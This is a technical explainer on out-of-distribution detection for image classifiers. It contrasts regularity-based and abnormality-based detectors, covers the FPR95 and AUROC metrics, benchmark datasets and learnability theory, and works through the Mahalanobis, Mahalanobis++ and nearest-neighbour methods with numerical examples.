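# Regularity-based and abnormality-based out-of-distribution detection: how they differ and what training each needs

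## What does an out-of-distribution detector decide, and how is it judged?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when a trained model in use receives an input that differs in kind from those it learned to handle. The term dates from 2017, and most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one class on a fixed list. Such a classifier has no output for "none of these". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who uploads a selfie to a food classifier. The network still returns the name of a dish.

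It may also return that name with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave the digit it picked an average probability of 91%.

A detector works alongside the classifier and decides whether to accept each input, letting the classifier's answer stand, or flag it. The response to a flag depends on the application. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) mentions calling in a person, steering towards a safe state, or making no prediction.

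### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) data are inputs of the kind the model learned to handle, and any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD). Testing a detector requires a more precise definition of "kind", and most researchers base it on the model's list of classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of some forty methods, uses the example of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and truck. A picture of a bird is ID for that classifier because bird is one of the ten classes, while a picture of an apple or a mountain is OOD because it belongs to none of them.

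The apple is an example of semantic shift, where test images belong to new classes. In covariate shift, the classes are known but the images look different because of blur, lighting or artistic style. If x is an image and y is its label, covariate shift changes P(x), the distribution of images, but not P(y|x), the probability of each label for a given image. Under semantic shift, the test labels have P(y) = 0 in the training data.

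Under the usual definition, a blurred image of a dog stays ID because it still shows a dog. The reason for this is practical, since systems normally withhold the classifier's answer when an input is flagged, and a detector that flags blurred dogs would discard answers the classifier may well get right. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should also catch covariate shift, such as blur, because it too can make a network's output unreliable. Yang, Zhou and colleagues allow exceptions for medical images and for game-playing systems built for a single environment, where it can be right to refuse any input that deviates from the training data.

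Some researchers define ID by outcome rather than by a list of classes, so an image is ID if the classifier gets it right. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call this failure detection, to distinguish it from the more common new-class detection. They also show that the class-based definition can be ambiguous. A classifier with two classes, dog and vehicle, may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat is then either a new class or an unusual animal, depending on how one describes what the network learned.

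*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) defines OOD more abstractly. Because no detector can be the best against every conceivable source of OOD inputs, it counts as OOD any input outside the support of the ID distribution, that is, any input to which that distribution gives zero density. This removes the need to guess what the unfamiliar inputs will be, although in practice nobody knows the support exactly and a test still needs actual OOD images. The paper also coined the working labels "regularity-based", for detectors that model the region ID data occupies, and "abnormality-based", for detectors that look for unusual behaviour by the network.

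Those images vary in difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble ID data, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. *COOkeD* (2025) distinguishes them by type of shift, with near-OOD images introducing only new classes and far-OOD images also looking markedly different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a photograph of a bottle is near-OOD and an image of a numeral is far-OOD.

### What a detector can read inside the network

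Suppose the apple photograph goes into the CIFAR-10 classifier. It enters as a grid of pixel values, and each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The vector that reaches the last layer, usually several hundred numbers long, holds the penultimate-layer features. Call it h. The last layer has a weight vector w and a constant b for each class, and from these it computes one raw score per class, the logit:

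z_k = w_k · h + b_k

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 100%:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With only three of the ten classes, the apple's logits might be 5 for bird, 3 for frog and 1 for truck. The probabilities are then 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. None of the classes fits, but the probabilities must add up to 100%, and most of that goes to the class with the largest logit. If bird's logit were 7, its probability would be 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of classifiers' overconfidence to the exponential used to compute these probabilities, which turns small additions to a logit into large changes in probability.

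The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. For example, subtracting 4 from logits of 5, 3 and 1 gives 1, −1 and −3 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. A detector can distinguish these two cases using the logits, but not using the probabilities alone.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a ReLU network's confidence can approach 100% as inputs move farther from the training data. ReLU units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually stays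 in a single region, where each logit changes at its own constant rate. The gap between the largest logit and the others therefore keeps growing, and the highest probability approaches 100%. Dividing all the logits by a fixed number, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays this. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, but it shows that a standard network does not necessarily become less confident as its inputs become less like the training data.

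The remaining source of information is gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change if each of a set of numbers changed slightly. These numbers can be the network's weights or the input's pixel values. The gradient has one entry for each number, so a gradient over the weights may have millions of entries. In the last layer, changing a weight in w_k changes z_k in proportion to the matching feature, so the gradient of z_k with respect to w_k is h. Gradients for earlier layers also reflect how the network computed h. Computing them requires a backward pass through the network but doesn't change the weights.

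All of these quantities come from a network trained only to tell its known classes apart, and that training did not specifically require it to represent what distinguishes an apple from every one of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises this kind of mismatch as a general objection, arguing that the detection problem is misspecified for supervised classifiers and that some errors will remain whether a detector uses features or logits.

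### From a score to a decision

A detector computes a single number, the score s(x), from an input x and compares it with a threshold τ. If a higher score means a more familiar input, the detector accepts x when s(x) ≥ τ and flags it otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the largest softmax probability as the score. Later papers call this method maximum softmax probability (MSP), and new detectors are still expected to outperform it.

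The invented scores below show how researchers judge a detector.

| Inputs | Scores, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| 20 ID | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.70, 0.62, 0.41 |
| 10 OOD | 0.89, 0.77, 0.65, 0.58, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.38, 0.33, 0.27 |

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Here 95% means 19 of the 20 ID inputs, and the highest threshold that accepts 19 is 0.62. Three of the ten OOD inputs, scoring 0.89, 0.77 and 0.65, are also accepted, so FPR95 is 30%; lower is better. Setting this threshold requires only ID scores, so an operator can do it without seeing any OOD inputs.

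AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a fixed threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The table has 20 × 10 = 200 such pairs. The OOD input at 0.89 outranks ten ID inputs, the one at 0.77 outranks four, and the one at 0.65 outranks two. The four OOD inputs from 0.45 to 0.58 each outrank only the ID input at 0.41. So 20 pairs are in the wrong order and 180 are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

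The same change in scores can affect the two measures very differently. If a single ID score in the table falls from 0.62 to 0.40, the threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs drops to 0.41. Seven OOD inputs then pass, and FPR95 rises from 30% to 70%, while AUROC falls only from 90% to 88%. FPR95 changes more because it depends heavily on the few ID inputs with the lowest scores, whereas AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD inputs.

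FPR95 also depends on which group counts as positive, so readers need to check this when comparing papers. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the original table, catching at least 95% of the ten OOD inputs means catching all ten. That requires a threshold above 0.89, which wrongly flags half of the ID inputs, so FPR95 is 50% instead of 30% for the same scores. AUROC is the same either way.

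AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can do well on it even when the network is badly overconfident. For example, the digit classifier gave the noise images an average probability of 91%, but it tended to give real digits even higher probabilities, and MSP separated the two groups with an AUROC of 90%.

Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in use. Suppose the detector in the table handles 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. It flags 70 of the OOD inputs and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 ID inputs. About seven in eight flags are then false alarms, even though the detector has a respectable AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that AUROC is not ideal for such imbalanced mixtures, and also reported a measure based on precision.

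### The usual test sets

Most comparisons use one image dataset as ID and other datasets, which supposedly share no classes with it, as OOD. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same numbers of images in 100 classes. ImageNet-1K, usually called ImageNet, has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

Among the OOD datasets, SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Textures has 5,640 images, each showing one of 47 patterns, such as stripes. The iNaturalist test set used with ImageNet has 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species. Places consists of images of scenes, and the version used with ImageNet has 9,822 images from 50 kinds of environment. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still tests on iNaturalist and Textures, along with newer collections.

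Some of these test sets contain objects from ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each set and found such objects in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of the Textures images and 2.5% of the iNaturalist images. For example, Places has a hayfield class and ImageNet has a hay class, so when a detector correctly accepts a hayfield image, it is counted as an error. If those images scored like ordinary ID images, even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 57% on Places, because it would accept 95% of the 59.5%. Cleaning the sets also improved some detectors' results more than others', so the contamination distorts comparisons between methods as well as the absolute figures.

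The division into near and far also needs care. Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets for CIFAR by content. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so they sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did, which makes near-OOD harder on ImageNet partly by construction. Far-OOD is not always easier for a given detector. On ImageNet, MSP reached an AUROC of 76.0% on near-OOD and 85.2% on far-OOD, but on CIFAR-100 it reached 80.3% on near-OOD and 77.8% on far-OOD.

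Far-OOD sets also differ from the ID data in source and style, and a detector may be reacting to the style. To separate the effect of style from that of new classes, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky assembled 31,807 images in 637 new classes from the larger collection that ImageNet comes from. They compared these with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in altered styles, and matched the images by their distance from ImageNet, as measured by an independent network. Recent detectors responded more strongly to the altered style than to the new classes.

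Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the ID side. The near-OOD AUROC of MSP on ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors also lost more than ten points. The problem also appeared in a later test by *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), where every ID image had undergone covariate shift. Fourteen earlier detectors scored between 49.8% and 69.0%, and the paper's own method reached 80.1%.

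The choice of ID test images matters for the same reason. In their ImageNet experiments, Seleznova and colleagues use ImageNetV2, a later collection of photographs for the same 1,000 classes, as ID images, and their OOD images include the Places subset and all of Textures. Zhang and colleagues class ImageNetV2 as covariate-shifted. This shift and the known objects in the OOD images both tend to make a detector of new classes look worse than it is.

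## What separates regularity-based from abnormality-based detection?

Regularity-based and abnormality-based detectors differ in what they assume. A detector has to assume something, because its designer usually has plenty of ID data but doesn't know which OOD inputs it will encounter. Seleznova and colleagues give a short proof that an assumption is necessary.

### Why every detector rests on an assumption

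Take any detector and any ID distribution. Let F be the set of inputs the detector flags, P_ID(F) the share of ID inputs that fall in F, and P_OOD(F) the share of OOD inputs that do. The detector makes an error when it flags an ID input or accepts an OOD input. If the two kinds of input are equally common, the probability of an error is

error = ½ P_ID(F) + ½ (1 − P_OOD(F)) = ½ (1 + P_ID(F) − P_OOD(F))

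So the detector does better than chance only if it flags a larger share of OOD inputs than of ID inputs. Since the OOD distribution is so far unrestricted, we can always choose one that puts no more of its inputs in the flagged region F than the ID distribution does, which makes the error at least 50%. For example, if a detector flags 5% of ID inputs and no OOD inputs, its error is 52.5%.

Seleznova and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem. It rules out a detector that works whatever the OOD inputs are, so a good result on one OOD test set cannot by itself guarantee a good result on another. The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because its proof allows an OOD distribution identical to the ID distribution, which nobody would call OOD and no detector could distinguish from ID. It also doesn't show that a damaging distribution is likely to arise in use.

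If the OOD distribution were known, the best rule would be to flag an input when its OOD density exceeds its ID density. Seleznova and colleagues object that an input's status would then depend on which other inputs occur. For example, an image with an ID density of 0.02 would count as OOD if its OOD density were 0.03 and as ID if that density were 0.01, although the classifier gives the same answer in both cases.

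### Recovering the support

They reply by defining OOD by the ID support, the set of inputs with positive ID density, so the detector's task becomes recovering that support. An ideal detector flags everything outside the support and nothing inside it. It therefore never flags an ID input, and its error is zero as long as all OOD inputs lie outside the support. The proof above no longer applies because an OOD distribution can cause a detector to fail only by placing inputs in the region the detector accepts, and the ideal detector accepts only inputs in the support.

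One weakness of this reply is that the support may be very wide. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so its support is the whole space and the ideal detector flags nothing. An input ten standard deviations from the mean counts as ID, even though one would never expect to see it. Images have bounded pixel values and don't follow a normal distribution, but rare or corrupted photographs can widen the support of real data in a similar way. A practical detector therefore uses a region that contains most of the ID data, say 95%, which means someone has to decide how improbable an input must be to count as OOD, a decision the definition by support was supposed to make unnecessary.

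Seleznova and colleagues also give a second definition of the ID distribution, as the distribution of inputs that the model can classify correctly. This would narrow the support but turn the task into failure detection. Their experiments follow the more common practice of counting whole datasets as ID or OOD, so the results provide little evidence about the second definition.

The other weakness is that a detector's designer has only a finite sample from the support. Learning theory studies whether such a sample is enough.

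### What ID samples can teach a detector

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied this question using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which deals with when a learner can reach a small error with high probability. They found a necessary condition for the problem to be learnable and proved several impossibility theorems, but noted that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

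Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examined which extra assumptions make the problem solvable. In their setting, the learner is given a family of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions, but not which pair it faces. It must produce a rule that is nearly as good as the best possible one, using samples from the ID distribution only.

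Their first result covers the case where all we know is that the ID and OOD supports don't overlap, which is what the support view guarantees. A perfect detector exists for every such problem, but no algorithm can reliably find a good one, however many samples it draws. Any finite sample fits infinitely many problems, so the algorithm can't determine which unseen inputs are ID and which are OOD. It may accept many OOD inputs if it accepts the gaps between its samples, or reject most of the ID data if it rejects them.

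Garov and Chaudhuri show that when a share α of inputs is OOD, no learning rule can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) on every such problem. If 10% of inputs are OOD, that bound is 9%, while accepting every input as ID gives an error of 10%. So the support view defines a correct answer, but ID samples are not enough in general to find it.

The table shows that stronger assumptions change the result. In the middle column, the number of samples can depend on the unknown ID distribution. In the last column, one number of samples must be enough for every problem in the family.

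| Assumption | Can a learner succeed with enough samples? | Can one fix the number of samples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| The supports don't overlap | No | No |
| The supports are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID support also has a known maximum diameter |
| The supports don't overlap, and the ID or OOD density has a known limit on how abruptly it changes | Yes | Yes, if the ID support also has a known maximum diameter |
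| The supports don't overlap, and the ID support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The supports don't overlap, the ID support is convex, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum diameter |

When the ID and OOD supports are more than τ apart, the algorithm draws a ball of radius τ around each training sample, accepts any input that falls in a ball and flags the rest. The separation ensures that no ball contains an OOD input, and the balls cover more of the ID distribution as samples accumulate. Detectors that measure the distance to the nearest training examples work similarly. However, the algorithm needs τ in advance, and τ depends on how close OOD inputs come to ID data, which can't be learned from ID samples.

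Limiting how steeply the density can change helps for a related reason. If the ID density is zero throughout the OOD support and cannot rise steeply, it must stay low near that support. The learner can then estimate the ID density and accept only regions where it is high.

Convexity can fail, as in that row, when most of the ID data lies exactly on the region's boundary. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a learner can safely accept the smallest convex shape that contains its samples. Garov and Chaudhuri give the example of a disc with nearly all the ID data on its rim and a small share ε inside. The smallest convex shape around any finite sample is then a polygon that meets the rim only at its corners. It covers at most ε of the ID data, so the learner would keep rejecting almost every ID input. Requiring the ID distribution to have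 a density removes the problem, because no appreciable share of the data can then lie exactly on the rim.

They also prove a no-free-lunch theorem about learning algorithms, whereas the theorem of Seleznova and colleagues is about one fixed detector. They show that no fixed number of samples is enough for every problem in the family if two conditions hold. First, there are arbitrarily large sets of points for which every division into ID and OOD occurs in some problem. Second, the family allows every way of spreading probability within the two supports.

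Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. This is plausible, although their theorems don't show which properties real image datasets have. Their main analysis also ignores class labels, and all the algorithms that succeed there model the region that ID data occupy. Its positive results therefore support regularity-based detection more than they support methods based on a classifier's behaviour.

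### The two assumptions

A regularity-based method assumes that ID data occupy a compact or structured region of a suitable feature space, and it flags inputs that lie well outside it. Seleznova and colleagues class density estimation as regularity-based, along with the Mahalanobis detector, which measures the distance to the nearest class mean, and the k-nearest-neighbours (KNN) detector, which measures the distance to nearby ID examples. Their own detector, GradPCA, is also regularity-based and measures how much of an input's gradient lies along directions computed from ID gradients.

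An abnormality-based method assumes that OOD inputs make the network behave in a characteristic way, and it looks for that behaviour. MSP, the baseline from the previous section, flags inputs for which the network's confidence is low. ReAct limits unusually large activations because they can make the network overconfident on OOD inputs. GAIA looks for disruptions in attribution maps, which use gradients to estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the output.

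Regularity-based detectors differ from abnormality-based ones in comparing the input with a model of ID data. Detectors from different families can use the same quantity, as GradPCA and GAIA do with gradients. Seleznova and colleagues classify confidence scores as abnormality-based because, they argue, the scores have no reference point and don't correspond to a distance in any well-defined feature space. They describe some detectors as hybrids of the two approaches.

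### A worked example with two features

A small invented example shows how the two approaches can disagree. A classifier takes two features, x1 and x2, and has two equally common classes. Inputs in each class are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 in each direction and no correlation. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the corresponding logits are 1.5·x1 and −1.5·x1, respectively. These logits give the correct class probabilities for every ID input, so any mistakes below don't come from a badly trained classifier.

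The confidence detector uses the top softmax probability. With two classes this equals 1 / (1 + exp(−3|x1|)), which doesn't depend on x2. The distance detector uses the squared distance to the nearer class mean. To reject 5% of ID inputs, the confidence detector must flag inputs with a top probability below about 0.64, and the distance detector must flag those with a squared distance above about 5.4.

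| Input (x1, x2) | Top probability | Confidence detector | Squared distance | Distance detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 0.989 | accepts | 0 | accepts |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | flags | 2.25 | accepts |
| (1.5, 6) | 0.989 | accepts | 36 | flags |
| (0, 6) | 0.5 | flags | 38.25 | flags |

The input (0, 0) lies halfway between the classes, so the classifier gives them equal probability. ID inputs still occur there, because the ID density is 64% of its value at a class mean. The confidence detector has flagged an input that the classifier is likely to get wrong, but such an input is not necessarily unfamiliar.

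At (1.5, 6) the ID density is about one 66-millionth of its value at the class mean. The network is as confident there as at the mean, because the logits ignore the second feature, which never helped separate the two classes. If every OOD input fell at this point, the confidence detector would have an AUROC of 50% and the distance detector almost exactly 100%. If they all fell at (0, 0), the confidence detector would reach 100% and the distance detector about 72%.

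Now suppose the OOD inputs all fall at (1.5, 0), exactly on a class mean. Confidence again gives an AUROC of 50%, and distance gives 0%, because every ID input lies farther from a mean than the OOD inputs do. This is the situation in the no-free-lunch theorem. An apple photograph might cause this if the network had learned only features that the apple shares with a typical bird.

The example also qualifies the claim that confidence has nothing to do with distance. Call the squared distances to the nearer and farther means d_near and d_far. In this example the gap between the two logits is exactly half the difference between those distances:

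top probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_far − d_near) / 2))

At (1.5, 6) the distances are 36 and 45. Half the difference is 4.5, which gives a confidence of 0.989. At (1.5, 0) the distances are 0 and 9, so the confidence is the same. Confidence here measures how much closer an input is to one class than to the other, while the distance detector measures how close it is to any class. The identity depends on the two classes having the same spread, and a real network's logits need not follow it. But it shows that a confidence score can contain information about ID geometry even when the detector stores no model of ID data.

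### Which part of the assumption can be checked?

Both detectors in the example depend on one assumption about ID inputs and another about OOD inputs. The distance detector needs ID inputs to lie near a class mean and OOD inputs to lie far from both means. The confidence detector needs ID inputs to receive high top probabilities and OOD inputs to receive low ones.

An operator can check the claims about ID inputs with ID data not used in training or fitting. In the example, about 95% of such inputs should pass each threshold. No amount of ID data can confirm the claims about OOD inputs. The definition of regularity-based detection states only the ID claim explicitly, which makes the assumption look safer than it is. The word "suitable" implies an OOD claim, since a feature space is suitable only if OOD inputs land outside the ID region. The definition of abnormality-based detection states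 its OOD claim explicitly.

Seleznova and colleagues recognise this problem for the features in a network's hidden layers, writing that it is unclear whether OOD inputs consistently leave the subspace that ID features occupy. They point to adversarial examples, inputs constructed to fool a network, which can imitate ID features. They expect gradients to be harder to imitate because gradients have many more dimensions, which is a reason to expect better separation but doesn't guarantee it.

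A theorem guarantees that some flagged inputs are OOD. Suppose we know exactly which subspace the ID features span. If an input's features have any component outside that subspace, and the features change continuously around that input, then the input lies outside the ID support. The converse doesn't hold, because an OOD input's features can also stay within the subspace. If ID features span the whole feature space, no input's features can leave it and the detector catches nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't show how many OOD inputs a detector will catch.

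Seleznova and colleagues defend GradPCA's assumption as explicit and empirically testable, unlike many of the heuristics behind other detectors. That is fair for its claim about ID gradients, but its claim that OOD gradients differ can only be tested on selected OOD data. Success on house numbers and textures is evidence about similar inputs, and how far it extends to unanticipated inputs is a matter of judgement.

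Regularity-based methods have the advantage that, once the designer has picked a feature space and a distance measure, a larger distance always means a less familiar input. Abnormal behaviour has no such fixed direction. Seleznova and colleagues describe work by Lee and AlRegib in which OOD inputs often produced larger gradients than ID inputs, and GradNorm, a detector based on the observation that ID inputs typically produce the larger gradients. These findings are compatible because the methods use different gradients. But a designer can't work out from the idea of abnormality alone whether to look for larger or smaller gradients, and has to observe OOD inputs or make a further assumption about them.

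### Other ways to sort detectors

In their survey, Yang and colleagues divide detectors into four groups by technique, and Garov and Chaudhuri use the same groups. Classification-based methods use a classifier's outputs or activations. Density-based methods estimate how probable an input is under the ID distribution, while distance-based methods measure how far it lies from ID examples or class centres. Reconstruction-based methods compress and rebuild inputs, then look for differences in how well this works for ID and OOD data.

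Density-based and distance-based methods fit the regularity-based family, and most classification-based methods fit the abnormality-based one. Reconstruction methods can belong to either. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which ID data vary most, and a detector can measure how much of an input is lost when it keeps only those directions. This is regularity-based because it compares the input with a model of ID data. But Seleznova and colleagues class a method by Kwon and co-authors as abnormality-based, although it also uses reconstruction. It examines the gradients of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, on the view that anomalous inputs would require more complex changes to the network.

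In a 2024 survey, Lu and co-authors instead divide methods by whether they intervene in the classifier's training. Training-driven methods do, while training-agnostic methods work with a classifier that is already trained. Both groups include regularity-based and abnormality-based methods. Among training-agnostic methods, the Mahalanobis detector is regularity-based and MSP is abnormality-based. Among training-driven methods, one by Wu and co-authors trains the network to align ID features with a particular subspace and push OOD features out of it. Seleznova and colleagues discuss it under regularity but call it a hybrid. They put another training-driven method, by Sharifi and co-authors, under abnormality. It adds a term to the training objective that makes OOD scores more consistent among similar inputs.

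Which classification to use therefore depends on the decision. Someone who cannot retrain a classifier needs to know whether a method is training-agnostic, which its family doesn't determine. Classifying methods by assumption is more useful for working out which OOD inputs a detector is likely to miss, as with (0, 0) and (1.5, 6) above. It was also useful to Seleznova and colleagues, because the two families did best under different conditions in their experiments.

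The word "abnormality" also has an older, narrower use in this field. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper, the source of MSP, includes an "abnormality module", a set of extra layers trained to tell clean training images from deliberately distorted ones, which serve as artificial outliers. Most of the methods that Seleznova and colleagues call abnormality-based, including MSP itself, have no such module.

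Seleznova and colleagues introduced the two categories in a paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as a broad division that was helpful for their own purposes. The names don't appear in the abstract, and there is little sign so far that other researchers have adopted them.

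## How do regularity-based methods model in-distribution data?

A regularity-based detector represents each input and describes the region of the representation space that ID inputs occupy. Most detectors take the representation from the classifier, usually the penultimate-layer features h, and differ mainly in the shapes they allow for the region. A simple choice is an ellipsoid around the mean of each class.

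### Distance to the nearest class mean

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the features of each class as a multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution. The fitting stage computes a mean μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix S for all classes:

μ_c = average of h over the training images of class c

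S = average of (h − μ_y)(h − μ_y)ᵀ over all training images, where y is each image's class

The covariance matrix records how widely features spread around their class mean in each direction. The detector then computes a new input's squared Mahalanobis distance to each class and scores the input by the smallest:

d_c(x) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

s(x) = −min_c d_c(x)

Multiplying by S⁻¹ measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. Suppose the variance is 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another. An input 2 units from the mean has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1 along the wide axis and 2²/0.25 = 16 along the narrow one. Its Euclidean distance is 2 in both cases. In a test by Lee and colleagues on CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance detected OOD images less well than the scaled distance.

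Under the Gaussian model, the log density of the features in class c is a constant minus half of d_c. The constant is the same for every class because the classes share S, so ranking inputs by distance to the nearest mean also ranks them by their density under the best-fitting class. Sharing S also makes estimation easier. If a network has 1,024 features, a separate matrix for each class would be 1,024 × 1,024, and ImageNet's 1,200 or so training images per class are very few for estimating a matrix that size.

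Lee and colleagues justify the model by its connection with softmax. Expanding the distance gives

−½ d_c = −½ hᵀS⁻¹h + μ_cᵀS⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c

The term −½ hᵀS⁻¹h is the same for every class, so it cancels when we convert these values into class probabilities. The remaining terms form a logit with weights S⁻¹μ_c and constant −½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and equal frequencies therefore lead to a softmax classifier. A softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian features, because many other feature distributions lead to the same probabilities. Lee and colleagues claim only that a trained classifier's features "might" be Gaussian.

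The distance keeps the term that cancels out of the confidence score, so only the distance detector flagged the input (1.5, 6) in the earlier two-feature example.

To support the Gaussian model, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean. This matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The result shows that distance to the class means separates the known classes well, but it doesn't show that the Gaussian model is accurate far from the means, where detection depends on it.

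Their full detector has two additions. It shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class, which widened the gap between ID and OOD scores in their experiments. It also combines distances from several layers using learned weights. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, FPR95 was 67.5% for MSP, 45.5% for the distance alone and 3.6% for the full detector, so the additions reduced it more than the basic distance did.

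### When feature lengths vary

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied the version now most common, which measures distance only in the penultimate layer. It works well with some networks and badly with others that classify just as accurately. One test used NINCO, a set of OOD images that Bitterwolf and colleagues had screened to exclude ImageNet objects. The detector had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B, an ImageNet classifier with 87.1% accuracy, but 31.3% with a vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy.

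Müller and Hein traced the problem to the lengths, or norms, of the feature vectors. If features are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance S, their squared length averages trace(S) + ‖μ‖², where the trace is the sum of the variances. In many dimensions, the length should stay close to the square root of this average. For example, with 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the length averages about 32 and has a standard deviation of only 0.7.

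The lengths of SwinV2-B's features varied much more than the fitted model implies, both between and within classes. The features also had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and their spread differed between classes, although the detector assumes a shared covariance. On a measure of how far the class variances depart from the shared ones, SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and the vision transformer 0.05.

Sharing one variance across classes can hide OOD inputs. Suppose that along one direction, class A's features have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while class B's have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5. If the classes are equally common, the shared variance is (0.25 + 25)/2, or about 12.6. An OOD input at 0 is eight of class A's standard deviations from that class's mean, but its squared distance under the shared variance is only 4²/12.6 ≈ 1.3. A class B image at 50 is two of class B's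 standard deviations from its mean, but its squared distance is 10²/12.6 ≈ 7.9. The detector therefore scores the OOD input as more in-distribution than the class B image.

With SwinV2-B, the detector tended to accept inputs with short feature vectors, whether they were ID or OOD. Müller and Hein then artificially changed the lengths of OOD feature vectors. Lengthening them improved detection and shortening them made it worse, which is stronger evidence that length affects detection than the correlation alone. This also explains some surprising failures on very simple images. An all-black or other single-colour image tends to produce weak activations and therefore a short feature vector, so the detector may accept it.

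Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before fitting and again before scoring:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

In the invented example, the standard deviation is one eighth of the mean in both classes, so scaling features to a common length would remove much of the mismatch. In SwinV2-B, this normalisation reduced the variance measure from 0.26 to 0.12 and the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, it reduced the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. Normalisation helped most for a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive objective, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. Its FPR95 fell from 95.5%, about what guessing would give, to 44.5%.

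Müller and Hein also tested 17 kinds of synthetic noise image, counting a detector as failing on a kind if its FPR95 was at least 10%. With three different networks, the original detector failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 kinds, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none.

Normalisation made the average result worse for three of the 44 networks. Two were vision transformers, including the one in the NINCO comparison. Their feature lengths already behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts, so their results fit the diagnosis. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50. Dividing by length can also discard useful information, since some researchers have found that OOD features tend to be shorter than ID features. Müller and Hein show that this tendency does not hold in general.

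### Distance to stored examples

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid assuming a Gaussian shape. Their KNN detector stores the normalised feature vector z = h / ‖h‖ of each training image. Given a new input, it finds the distance from the input's z to every stored vector, sorts these distances and uses the k-th smallest:

s(x) = −‖z − z_(k)‖

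Since every z has length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so the detector compares only the directions of feature vectors.

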